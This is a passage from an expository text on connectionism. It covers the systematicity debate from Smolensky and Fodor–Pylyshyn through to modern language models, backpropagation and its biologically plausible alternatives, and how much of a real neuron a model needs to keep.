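3. A complete, formal and precise description of the processor is generally workable only at the level of the units. Any description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or inexact.

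The third claim makes Smolensky's view a rival to symbolic theories. If some program of rules and symbols described intuition exactly, a network could still run the program, but it would merely implement it, as a computer's circuits implement software. Smolensky wrote that this would be a "genuine defeat". He compared symbolic theories to Newton's mechanics, which explains a great deal although quantum mechanics shows it is only approximately true.

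Smolensky also wrote that "subsymbolic models should not be viewed as neural models". He compared typical models with the cortex. Both have many continuously changing quantities and keep their knowledge in adjustable connections. But neurons, unlike the models' units, have positions in space and exchange several types of signal, and where a synapse sits on a dendrite affects how its signal combines with others. Smolensky was not sure what a unit corresponds to. It might be the voltage of a cell body, the average firing rate of a neuron, or the average for a whole population.

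The meanings assigned to the units are even further from neuroscience. The features in the past-tense model came from linguists' descriptions of speech sounds, because nobody knew how the brain codes verbs. Smolensky thought that most of the available facts about the brain were of the wrong kind, since they described how its parts are arranged rather than how their activity changes. He compared a modeller with only these facts to an astronomer who has plenty of data on the planets' coloured bands but has never heard of Newton's laws.

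A sub-symbolic theory therefore describes a level finer than concepts but coarser than neurons. Smolensky hoped that the best models would eventually prove to be good approximations to the underlying neural systems, but he called it a fallacy to reject a model because it lacks some neural feature. He also noticed that connectionists seeking more powerful models were increasingly guided by mathematics rather than the brain. His hypothesis does not, then, support the claim that the units must resemble real neurons.

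Prince and Pinker objected that having elements finer than concepts does not distinguish networks from symbolic theories. Linguists had long written symbolic rules for features that speakers do not consciously use, such as whether a sound is voiced. Smolensky agreed that the fineness of the elements and the type of computation are separate matters. By "sub-symbolic" he meant the combination of fine elements and numerical processing, and he deliberately left symbolic theories of fine features out of his comparison. His conclusion therefore counts only against symbolic theories whose symbols stand for conscious concepts.

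### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wanted to express common sense in logic. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), a draft of his comment on Smolensky's paper, he called a level between symbols and neurons plausible enough to explore, but found it "somewhat implausible" that existing networks would model it. His objection concerned what a trained network could represent rather than how it learned. A PDP network could identify a kitchen from properties such as containing a stove. McCarthy called these predicates unary, because each is true or false of a single thing. But a butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room, and no list of its own properties expresses that. Adding this concept might mean discarding the network and building another. McCarthy wanted representations to have "elaboration tolerance",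 the ability to take in new kinds of fact without being rebuilt.

In the published comment he added an example about NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud by adjusting 20,000 weights. An English speaker who is told that Q stands for a "ch" sound in Chinese names can use this fact immediately, surely without resetting thousands of synapses at once.

Smolensky conceded that the criticism was "on target" for the networks of the day. Extending a task slightly usually meant scrapping the model, which he took as a sign of immaturity. He replied that networks could represent relations with units that stand for a combination of an item and its role. For the letter Q, he suggested that a reader first applies the new rule slowly and consciously, and that practice gradually moves it into the weights of the intuitive processor. If so, readers should make more mistakes when the new rule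 changes a letter with familiar English sounds, such as T. But the conscious rule interpreter would also have to be a network, one that could store a sentence after a single exposure, and Smolensky admitted that nobody knew whether his proposal for this would work.

Large language models have since provided an answer to McCarthy's point about Q that neither man proposed. A user can state a new convention in the prompt, and the model can apply it without any change to its weights, because its pattern of activity holds the new fact.

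### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published the most influential objection to connectionism in 1988. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that Ann introduced Bill to Claire can also think that Bill introduced Claire to Ann. There are no "punctate" minds, which can have one of these thoughts but not the other.
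2. Classical symbols explain this. A symbolic system represents the first thought as something like I(a, b, c), which contains a symbol for the relation and one for each person. A system that can build this expression can also build I(b, c, a) from the same parts.
3. A network without such parts does not explain it. It might represent one thought with one pattern and have no pattern for the other.
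4. A network with such parts merely implements a symbolic system, and the explanation belongs to the symbols.

They concluded that connectionism can at best describe how the brain implements symbolic thought. This argument does not depend on how simple the units are, because adding dendrites and ion channels to each unit would not determine whether the network represented Ann, Bill and Claire as separate parts.

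The argument also allows that a network can behave systematically, since engineers could copy a computer's circuits in units and weights. Michael Goodale and Salvador Mascarenhas illustrate this in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store them as a list and use all four perfectly. But if every speaker of the language had all four, a list would not explain why, because a list of three would be just as possible.

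### Is thought systematic, and do symbols explain it?

Some critics reject the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kent Johnson argued in 2004 that precise definitions of systematicity make the claim either trivial or false. Millière describes a related connectionist strategy of denying that human thought is as orderly as the argument requires. People and language models both reason more accurately when a problem has familiar and plausible content. This is good evidence that people do not always reason from the form of an inference alone. But doing worse on unfamiliar problems is a much milder failure than understanding one sentence and being unable to understand the same words in another order.

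Other critics reject the second premise. Kenneth Aizawa and others pointed out that a symbolic system can also be punctate. Its grammar could allow only the symbol for Ann in first place, and the system would then represent Ann introducing Bill but never Bill introducing Ann. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that somebody has to add this restriction, which complicates the grammar, so symbols are systematic by default. This is a fair point about simplicity, but symbolic theories still do not meet the standard that Fodor and Brian McLaughlin set for networks in 1990, which was that systematicity must follow from the theory as a matter of natural law.

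### Binding without separate symbols

Smolensky attacked the third and fourth premises together. He argued that a network can represent a sentence's parts and their roles without storing them as separate symbols. His method, the tensor product, multiplies every number in the pattern for an item by every number in the pattern for its role. Take these patterns, leaving out the verb for simplicity:

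- John = (2, 1) and Mary = (1, 3)
- lover = (1, 1) and beloved = (1, −1)

Adding John to Mary gives (3, 4) whoever loves whom. Binding each person to a role first keeps the two sentences apart. In the grids below, each row comes from one number in the person's pattern and each column from one number in the role's:

| | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|
| First person bound to lover | [2, 2; 1, 1] | [1, 1; 3, 3] |
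| Second person bound to beloved | [1, −1; 3, −3] | [2, −2; 1, −1] |
| Sum | [3, 1; 4, −2] | [3, −1; 4, 2] |

To find the lover in the first sentence, the network multiplies each row of the sum by the pattern for lover, entry by entry, and adds the products within each row. This gives 3 + 1 = 4 and 4 − 2 = 2. Dividing by 2, the squared length of the role pattern, gives (2, 1), the pattern for John. Doing the same with the pattern for beloved gives (1, 3), the pattern for Mary.

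The same operations work for any pair of people, so if a network built this way can represent John loving Mary, it can also represent Mary loving John. Yet every number in the sum mixes contributions from both people, and no unit or group of units holds the symbol for John alone. A drawback is that each binding multiplies the number of units needed. If items take 100 numbers and roles take 10, one binding needs 1,000 units, and binding the result to a further role needs 10,000.

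Fodor and McLaughlin answered that parts which exist only in a mixture cannot cause anything, and that networks can just as well be trained to be unsystematic. The first objection is weak, because a network can work directly on the mixture. David Chalmers showed in 1990 that a network could transform sentences coded in roughly this way without first extracting their parts. The second objection is stronger, since a tensor-product network is systematic because its designer gave it roles that accept any item. Smolensky accepted that networks need such ingenious design to be systematic and that symbol systems do not. He showed that a network can have structure without being a classical symbol system, but he did not show that ordinary networks will acquire that structure.

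### Learning to be systematic

Experiments can test whether training alone can make a network systematic. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman trained a network to predict the next word in sentences built from 23 words. It learned to predict a singular verb after "man" even when a clause about dogs and cats came between them. The philosopher Robert Hadley proposed a harder test, in which a network must understand "Mary loves John" even if "Mary" was never the subject of a sentence in its training.

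By 2018 João Loula, Marco Baroni and Brenden Lake had trained networks that could carry out the command "jump around right" although the phrase had never appeared in training. The same networks did very badly on commands that were longer, or even shorter, than those in training.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni said in *Nature* that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They tested people and a transformer on small invented languages in which some words name coloured discs and others are instructions. If "fep" means a blue disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "fep blicket" means three blue discs. Other instructions swap two sequences or surround one disc with copies of another. One colour word appears in the examples only on its own, and the people and the network had to combine it with the instructions. People answered correctly about 80% of the time, and the network did about as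 well.

The network had learned this skill from a long series of such languages, each with four colour words and three instruction words. Its weights were fixed during the test, so it had to work out the new language from examples in its input. If the result held generally, it would count against the third premise, because an ordinary network with no built-in symbols would have learned to recombine parts as people do.

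Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic, using the same instructions and 100 new test phrases. The network got 51 phrases right for every assignment of words to colours, 24 for only some assignments, and 25 for none. A systematic learner's accuracy should not depend on which colour is shown only on its own, but on one phrase, very similar to one that Lake and Baroni had used successfully, the network's accuracy was 62% when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow.

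The network had trained on instructions that produced two to eight discs, and it could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new networks on instructions that never produced exactly four discs. These networks could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times, although they had practised with three and five. This failure is especially damaging because the length of the answer cannot explain it.

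These results show that Lake and Baroni declared success too early. Nobody has tested people on the same 100 phrases, though it is hard to believe that an adult who had learned "three times" and "five times" would fail on "four times". The networks tested were also small and trained on one narrow family of tasks. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite Lake and Baroni's finding that GPT-4, a large language model released in 2023, scored only 58% on the original task, but much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4.

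### Language models and the argument in 2026

Language models provide the best evidence against the fourth premise, that a network with structured representations must be implementing classical symbols. Researchers have found mechanisms in these models that bind items to roles. One of them, the induction head, looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it, whatever the words are. Millière calls the binding in these models "fuzzy". A model keeps roles and items in different directions of its activity patterns, but these directions do not always behave like separate memory slots, so an item is only partly independent of its role.

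Defenders of symbolic theories, including Jake Quilty-Dunn and his colleagues, reply that networks that match people on structured tasks must be implementing a symbolic "language of thought". Millière answers that if fuzzy binding counts as a language of thought, the theory no longer makes any distinctive claim. He is right that the dispute would then be only about words. The findings fit quite well with Smolensky's 1988 view that rules and symbols describe the network approximately, and that an exact account has to be given at the level of the units.

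Rothschild reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Goodale and Mascarenhas. He quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who wrote in 2002 that there were "principled reasons" why connectionist models could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. Rothschild thinks this is no longer plausible, because gradual correction of errors has produced networks that do far more than recognise patterns. He accepts that it is still debatable how systematic these networks are, and he attributes part of their success to their architecture.

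The two sides dispute the third premise, that networks without built-in symbols cannot account for systematic thought, but they understand it differently. Rothschild rejects it as a claim about ability, and the performance of language models strongly supports him. Goodale and Mascarenhas defend it mainly as a claim about explanation. They argue that even a network that always understood both "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" would not by itself explain why no human mind understands only one of them. Connectionists could answer that people learn from a language in which nearly every noun appears as both subject and object, so a learner who understood only one of the two sentences would keep making errors and being corrected. The explanation would then lie in the learning process and the language rather than in the architecture. This still has to be shown for learners with as little experience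 as a child has, but a machine can be systematic whether or not anyone can explain why people are.

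## Learning by backpropagation, and whether brains do it

The perceptron rule could not train hidden units because it could not identify which weights had caused a wrong answer. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A crude solution is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and see whether the error grows or shrinks. But a network with 60 million weights would need 60 million runs for a single round of corrections. Backpropagation gets the same information about every weight from one forward run and one backward pass, which together take about as much computation as three forward runs.

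### One update, with numbers

Take a network with one layer of hidden units and a single output unit. Let wⱼᵢ be the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ the weight from hidden unit j to the output. The forward run computes each hidden unit's weighted sum sⱼ and activation hⱼ, and then the output y:

sⱼ = wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + …

hⱼ = f(sⱼ)

y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …

If the correct answer is t, the error is E = ½(y − t)². The chain rule of calculus shows how fast E changes with each weight, and every weight then moves a little in the direction that reduces E:

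δ = y − t

change in vⱼ = −η δ hⱼ

δⱼ = δ vⱼ f′(sⱼ)

change in wⱼᵢ = −η δⱼ xᵢ

Here f′ is the slope of f. The rule for the output weights is essentially the one that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. The advance is the third equation, which assigns each hidden unit a share of the error, δⱼ, in proportion to its influence on the output. With several output units, δⱼ is the sum of the hidden unit's shares from each. In a deeper network, the same step passes the error back from layer to layer.

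Suppose both inputs are 1, the correct answer is 1, and η is 0.1. Suppose also that f leaves positive sums unchanged (so its slope is 1) and turns negative ones into zero. With the starting weights in the table, the hidden activations are 1 and 0.5, and the output is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. So δ is −1, δ₁ is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5, and δ₂ is −1 × −1 = 1.

| Weight | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁₁ and w₁₂ (inputs to hidden unit 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | +0.05 each | 0.55, 0.55 |
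| w₂₁ and w₂₂ (inputs to hidden unit 2) | 1, −0.5 | −0.1 each | 0.9, −0.6 |
| v₁ (hidden unit 1 to output) | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 |
| v₂ (hidden unit 2 to output) | −1 | +0.05 | −0.95 |

On the next run the hidden activations are 1.1 and 0.3, and the output is 0.66 − 0.285 = 0.375, which is closer to 1. Hidden unit 2 inhibits the output, so the procedure made it less active, although nobody had specified what it ought to do.

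Others had used backpropagation before Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published it in 1986. The control engineers Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson used the same chain of derivatives around 1960, and Seppo Linnainmaa described an efficient general version for computer programs in 1970. Paul Werbos proposed applying it to neural networks in the 1970s, and David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at it independently by 1985. The 1986 paper made the method famous by showing that hidden units trained this way learn to represent useful features that no one specified.

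### Out of favour and back

*Connectionist ideas and algorithms*, a survey from this first revival, attributes it above all to powerful learning algorithms, helped by faster computers. The enthusiasm faded during the 1990s. Training was slow, most data sets were so small that a large network could memorise them, and adding layers often made networks worse. Sepp Hochreiter explained the problem with extra layers in 1991. Backpropagation multiplies the blame by a weight and a slope at every layer, and the slope of the S-shaped function that most researchers used for f is never more than 0.25. If the weights are around 1, ten layers shrink the signal about a millionfold, so the early layers hardly learn. Many researchers moved to support vector machines, which did well on small data sets and had a single best solution that a computer could reliably find. But by the end of the decade, LeCun's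 convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, were reading more than a tenth of the cheques in the United States.

Starting in 2006, Hinton and others got deeper networks to work by pre-training them. Each layer first learned without labels to capture the structure of its input, and backpropagation then adjusted the whole network. According to *Deep Learning for AI*, two graduate students used graphics processors (GPUs) in 2009 to train a network that slightly outperformed the best existing systems on a standard speech test, and by 2012 a system developed from it had significantly improved Google's voice search.

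In the same year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the ImageNet competition with the network now known as AlexNet. It had 60 million adjustable weights in eight layers, and they trained it for about six days on two GPUs with 1.2 million labelled photographs. The competition counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. *Deep Learning for AI* describes it as basically the kind of convolutional network that LeCun had been developing for many years, with a few novelties. One was dropout, which switches off hidden units at random during training so that none can rely too much on particular others.

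GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion weights, nearly 3,000 times as many as AlexNet, and its training took more than half a million times as much arithmetic. The inputs to networks have also changed since the 1980s. In *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) point out that modern networks learn from raw pixels and sounds instead of input units that a researcher has labelled by hand.

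Faster hardware mainly solved the problem of slow training. Scale also solved the shortage of data, at first through the huge effort of labelling ImageNet. For language, the solution was partly a new method: a network that learns by predicting the next word needs no labels and can train on almost any text. Training deep networks also required new methods. Units like those in the worked example have a slope of 1 whenever they are active, so the slope no longer shrinks the signal. Residual connections, introduced in 2015, add a layer's input to its output, which gives the signal a direct route back through networks of 50 layers or more. The critics of the 1990s were right about the networks they could build, but those faults turned out not to be limits of backpropagation itself.

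### Does feedback need the same weights?

Engineers could achieve all this whether or not brains learn in the same way, and many neuroscientists doubt that they do. In 1989 Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, made the case against backpropagation in the brain. Calculating δⱼ, a hidden unit's share of the error, requires vⱼ, the strength of the unit's connection to the output. One objection is that chemical synapses carry signals forwards only, so a brain would need a second set of connections running backwards, with strengths that always match the first.

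In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and his colleagues showed that a network can learn without this match. Their method, feedback alignment, sends the error back through random weights that never change, and the forward weights gradually adapt to the feedback. Suppose both random weights in the worked example are 1. The first update then makes hidden unit 2 more active, although it inhibits the output, and the output rises only from 0 to 0.055. But v₂ also rises, from −1 to −0.95. It will keep rising as long as the output is too low, and if it becomes positive, the feedback to hidden unit 2 will have the right sign.

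Feedback alignment works in shallow networks but fails in deep ones. In *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026) used it to train AlexNet on ImageNet and got 0.1% of the photographs right, no better than guessing among a thousand classes. They traced the problem to repetitive corrections. In a smaller network, 100 successive corrections to one layer pointed in effectively about 12 different directions, against almost 100 for backpropagation. Normalising the units' activity and spreading each correction over more directions raised the ImageNet result to 20.2%. In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead sent the output error to each layer through a small trainable network. On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, their method slightly beat backpropagation with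 AlexNet (61.7% against 61.3%) but did much worse with a 32-layer network split into 16 parts (50.5% against 68.0%).

Feedback that stays closer to the forward weights works much better. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes a variant that copies only the signs of those weights and approaches backpropagation's performance on ImageNet. A rule due to John Kolen and Jordan Pollack needs no copying. Each forward weight and its backward partner receive the same correction, and both decay slightly. If each update removes a fraction λ of every weight, the difference between the partners shrinks by a factor of (1 − λ)ⁿ after n updates, so they converge from any starting values. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, cite a 2019 experiment in which a 50-layer network trained with this rule got 23.9% of ImageNet images wrong on its first guess, compared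 with 22.9% with backpropagation.

This answers Crick's version of the objection well, since the brain would not have to copy any weights. But it would still have to pair up its connections and give both members of each pair the same two signals, and nobody has shown that it does this.

### Can neurons signal errors with a sign?

The blame can be positive or negative, but a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. It would also have to keep the error signal separate from its ordinary activity. Predictive coding, a theory of the cortex that modellers have turned into a learning method, solves the second problem by giving each layer separate error units, which register the difference between a unit's actual activity and the activity predicted from the layer before. To represent the sign, an error neuron could fire above or below a resting rate, or one group of neurons could signal excess and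 another shortfall. In 2020 Rebecca Jordan and Georg Keller reported evidence for two such groups in mice. Some neurons in the visual cortex responded when an animal saw less motion than its running should have produced, and others when it saw more.

To learn, a predictive coding network holds its input and the correct answer fixed while the hidden activities settle into values that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible in total. If ε (epsilon) is the remaining error at the output, the error at hidden unit j settles at

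εⱼ = ε vⱼ

In the worked example, ε settles at 4/9 and the hidden errors at 2/9 and −4/9, in the same proportions as backpropagation's −1, −0.5 and 1. The signs differ only because ε measures how far the output falls short instead of how far it overshoots. Each weight then changes according to the error at its receiving end and the activity at its sending end, both of which would be available close to the synapse. But the standard version still uses vⱼ in both directions, so the objection about matching weights remains.

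The errors also fade with depth. Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026) explain in *Error Highways* that the first signal is multiplied by the step size of the settling process each time it crosses a layer. With a step size of 0.1, only one ten-billionth of it gets through ten layers. They added direct connections from the output to selected hidden layers and trained networks of up to 128 layers. In *SpatialPC*, Prada, Matsumoto and Mali (2026) arranged a chain of 256 groups of units on a grid with shortcuts, so that the error could reach all of them in 18 steps instead of 255. Their network recognised 97.6% of handwritten digits, about the same as a 128-layer network trained by backpropagation. Both teams used only digits and small pictures of clothes, which are easy tests. The results are therefore better evidence that the error reaches the early layers than that predictive coding can rival backpropagation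 on hard problems.

### Does learning need separate phases?

In backpropagation, the network computes an answer, stores every activation, and then runs a different calculation in the opposite direction. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) objects that biological circuits operate continuously, without clearly separated phases for learning and inference.

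Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio answered part of this objection in 2017 with equilibrium propagation, which uses the same kind of processing throughout. The network first settles freely on an answer. A slight nudge then moves the output towards the correct answer, and the network settles again. In the simplest case the weight between units i and j changes by

change in w = (η/β) × (hᵢhⱼ after the nudge − hᵢhⱼ before it)

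where β (beta) is the strength of the nudge. This is Hebb's rule applied once forwards and once in reverse, and as β approaches zero it gives the same corrections as an exact calculation of the gradient. But a synapse would have to remember the first state until the second was ready.

A predictive coding network can avoid this comparison because all its prediction errors are zero in the free state, which leaves nothing to subtract. In October 2025, the thesis *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* named very deep networks and data sets as large as ImageNet as the main challenge for such methods. Eight months later, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a ten-layer network on the full ImageNet set. By the measure used for AlexNet, the network's error rate was 14.0% when training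 used only the nudged state, 13.2% when it compared two opposite nudges, and 12.2% with backpropagation. All three beat AlexNet's 15.3%, though ImageNet had long ceased to be a frontier test by then. *PotentialEP* (2026) extends equilibrium propagation to small networks that generate images.

The objection about phases has only a partial answer, because even the single-state version has to let its activities settle before it changes its weights, and something outside the network has to randomly choose the direction of each nudge.

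Local learning has advanced furthest in language models, though the methods used there resemble the brain less. In *SOLO*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided 24-layer transformers into two or four parts and passed no error signal between them. Each part learned separately to predict the next word, using a copy of the last part's output weights. A model with 2 billion weights and two parts averaged 45.8% on six language tests, against 46.1% for the same model trained by ordinary backpropagation. But ordinary backpropagation still ran through as many as twelve layers inside each part. The result shows that a language model can learn without one error signal running all the way through it, though not that a rule available to neurons could train one.

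### Hebbian learning today

Hebbian learning meets the biological objections most easily, because it uses only the activity at the two ends of a connection. Besides taking no account of errors, it is unstable in its simplest form, since a stronger connection makes joint activity more likely, and this strengthens the connection further. Oja's rule, a common remedy, adds a decay term:

change in w = η y (x − yw)

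where x is the sender's activity and y the receiver's.

Neuroscientists have added a third factor to account for learning from reward. *Does computational neuroscience need new synaptic learning paradigms?* (Brea and Gerstner, 2016) describes how joint activity leaves a temporary trace at a synapse, which becomes a lasting change only if a modulating signal arrives before it fades. Dopamine is a good candidate for this signal because its level follows reward. Such rules can explain how a rat learns habitual routes in a water maze. Brea and Gerstner were less satisfied with explanations of flexible behaviour. The standard learning rules did not account for how a driver who hears once about roadworks can choose a different way home hours later. A more basic difficulty is that a reward signal broadcast to a whole region indicates that something went well but not which synapses were responsible,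 so much of the credit assignment problem remains unsolved.

Current work tries to supply the missing direction. Hua, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction*, combine Oja's rule with a global signal that sets the sign of the changes, and they report a much smaller gap to backpropagation on ImageNet. *RECAP* (2026) leaves a recurrent network untrained and uses Hebbian learning only to strengthen the links between units that are often active together for the same class of image. In *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026), a program searches for a learning rule, so a person doesn't have to invent one. It lists simple products of the quantities available at a connection and learns how much weight to give each.

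Al Mubasher and Awad conclude that no strictly local rule, meaning one that does not send any error signal back through the network, has matched backpropagation on the full ImageNet set or in a large language model. The methods that come closest all approximate the gradient. This indirectly supports the idea that a brain must also approximate the gradient, but only weakly, because researchers have put far more effort into gradient methods and have built their hardware around them.

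The resemblance between trained networks and visual cortex is weaker evidence about how the brain learns than it may seem. Saxe and colleagues report that the best image classifiers explained 60% of the variation in the responses of neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys, but networks that were much worse at classification explained only 5% less. In a comparison with human brain scans, untrained networks with random weights did nearly as well as trained ones. Much of the resemblance must therefore come from the arrangement of the units or the method of comparison, and neither shows how the brain learns.

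### Hinton's comparison

Hinton spent decades looking for ways a brain might do something like backpropagation. In 2022 he proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm, which has no backward pass and trains each layer to be more active for real data than for fake data. Al Mubasher and Awad report that a 2025 version of the algorithm got 26% of ImageNet photographs right, compared with 76% for a standard 50-layer network trained by backpropagation.

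By 2023 Hinton suspected that backpropagation might be better than whatever the brain does. He told MIT Technology Review that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and that large language models had at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. If so, backpropagation is remarkably good at storing knowledge in a limited number of connections. The comparison is rough, since much of the brain handles vision and movement, and nobody knows how much one synapse stores compared with one weight. It also doesn't show that backpropagation learns more from each example. Hinton himself says that a brain has many connections and little experience, while a language model has far fewer connections and a huge amount of experience, so the two may need different learning methods.

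Hinton also argues that digital hardware is better than brains at sharing knowledge. Thousands of identical copies of a network can each study different data and average their corrections, so that every copy gains what any one of them has learned. Brains cannot do this, because each brain's synapses suit only its own neurons. People have to pass on knowledge in sentences, which carry perhaps a hundred bits each, whereas copies of a network can exchange billions of numbers. Hinton grants that brains use less energy, running on about 20 watts.

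If either argument is right, the biological objections to backpropagation count against it as a theory of the brain but not as a way to build intelligent machines. The fidelity claim would then be wrong about learning rules, and copying the brain's rule could make a machine worse. Engineers might still prefer local rules because, as *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* points out, they move less information between layers and could save energy on suitable hardware. Saving energy is a reason to borrow from the brain, but it would apply equally to a local rule that no brain has used.

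## How much of a real neuron a model must keep

Even if brains and machines learn by different rules, engineers might still have to copy the cell, because an artificial unit might omit something that thought depends on. Neuroscientists have built models at many levels of detail between the unit and the atom. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) compares how much computation most of these models need, in arithmetic operations per millisecond of a neuron's activity.

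### From the weighted sum to the atom

A weighted sum has no time in it. The leaky integrate-and-fire model adds time by treating the cell membrane as a leaky store of electric charge:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + RI

V is the voltage across the membrane, V₀ its resting value, I the incoming current and R the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ (tau) sets how quickly the charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets V.

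Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, the threshold is 20 millivolts above rest, and each spike resets V to rest. A steady current that would hold the voltage 19 millivolts above rest never makes the cell fire. With a current that would hold it at 25, the voltage reaches the threshold in 32 milliseconds, so the cell fires about 31 times a second. With one that would hold it at 40, the cell fires about 72 times a second. The firing rate is zero up to a certain input and then rises with the input, much like the output of a unit that turns negative sums into zero. For steady inputs, a unit is therefore roughly an integrate-and-fire neuron with the spike timing left out.

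The Izhikevich model adds a second variable for the cell's recovery after a spike. A modeller can adjust four parameters to make the model fire regularly, in bursts or in rapid chatter.

In both models the spike is a rule that the modeller adds by hand. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained in 1952 how the membrane produces it, using measurements from the giant axon of the squid:

C dV/dt = I − g₁m³h(V − E₁) − g₂n⁴(V − E₂) − g₃(V − E₃)

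C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three terms after I are the currents of sodium, potassium and a general leak. Each g is a current's maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation that depends on the voltage. A rise in voltage opens the sodium channels, and sodium flows in and raises the voltage further. The sodium channels then close while potassium flows out and brings the voltage down again.

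A many-compartment model divides the dendrites and axon into short pieces, gives each its own ion channels, and lets current flow between neighbouring pieces. An input to a distant branch reaches the cell body later and weaker than one that arrives close to it, and a branch can produce a local spike of its own. Some models have thousands of pieces, though two to five may often be enough.

Molecular dynamics follows individual atoms as they move in and around a single channel. Most runs cover less than a microsecond, while a channel may take milliseconds or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this method only to supply the coarser models with facts about channels.

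| Model | What the computer keeps track of | Operations per neuron per millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | One activation, without time | About two per input at each update |
| Integrate-and-fire | One voltage | 4 to 40 |
| Izhikevich | A voltage and a recovery variable | 10 to 40 if coarse, up to thousands if accurate |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | A voltage and three gate variables | A few hundred to well over 1,000 |
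| Many-compartment | The same for every piece of the cell | Roughly the Hodgkin–Huxley cost times the number of pieces |
| Molecular | The position of every atom | Out of reach for a whole neuron |

In a large spiking network the synapses usually cost more than the cells, because each neuron has thousands of them.

### One neuron as a deep network

The artificial unit reflects what neuroscientists knew about neurons in the 1950s, as Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) points out. To find out how much more a real neuron does, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to imitate simulated neurons. Each network received the same incoming spikes as the simulated neuron and had to predict, millisecond by millisecond, whether the neuron would fire.

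A network with a single hidden unit, given the last 80 milliseconds of input, imitated an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses almost perfectly. Ordinary fully connected networks, however deep or wide, failed to imitate a many-compartment model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with 12 ion channels in each dendritic compartment. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at successive moments, succeeded with seven layers of 128 units. Given one random millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it did not, this network gave the higher score to the one in which it fired 99.1% of the time. The cell is silent in most milliseconds, so even this score allows a fair number of false alarms. The network also accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the voltage at the cell body. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021),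 the journal version, gives a range of five to eight layers.

Most of this depth came from one kind of channel, the NMDA receptor. It lets much current through only when a neurotransmitter has reached it and the voltage around it is already high, so the effect of one input depends on whether neighbouring inputs are active. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units imitated the cell just as well. They also tested one branch of another cell, with nine synapses and NMDA receptors, and needed four hidden units to imitate it. One of these units responded best when the inputs arrived in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body.

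In 2020 Albert Gidon, Matthew Larkum and their colleagues reported recordings from human cortical tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. Some dendrites produced their largest spikes when the input was just above the threshold, and smaller ones as the input grew. A computer model showed that such a dendrite can compute XOR. If each of two pathways delivers just enough current, either one alone triggers a large spike, while both together deliver too much and trigger a smaller one. The proof that one unit cannot compute XOR assumes that the unit never responds less to a larger sum, and these dendrites violate that assumption.

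In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued that dendritic spikes make a neuron resemble a small convolutional network. He concluded that older estimates of the brain's computing power were much too low and that a technological singularity (runaway growth of machine intelligence) was unlikely this century.

### What the cost of an imitation measures

This argument holds only if thought uses everything a neuron does. An exact model of a transistor has to include its temperature, its leakage currents and the shape of every change in voltage, but a program running on the chip depends only on whether the transistor is on or off. The amount of computation needed to imitate a component shows how complicated its behaviour is, but is little evidence of how much of that behaviour the larger system uses.

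Beniaguev and his co-authors also warn that a smaller network than theirs might do as well. Their simulated cell received random input, so the network had to predict responses to many patterns that may never occur in a working brain. Although the network is large compared with a single unit, it ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation it imitated. Most of the arithmetic in that simulation therefore makes almost no difference even to when that one cell fires.

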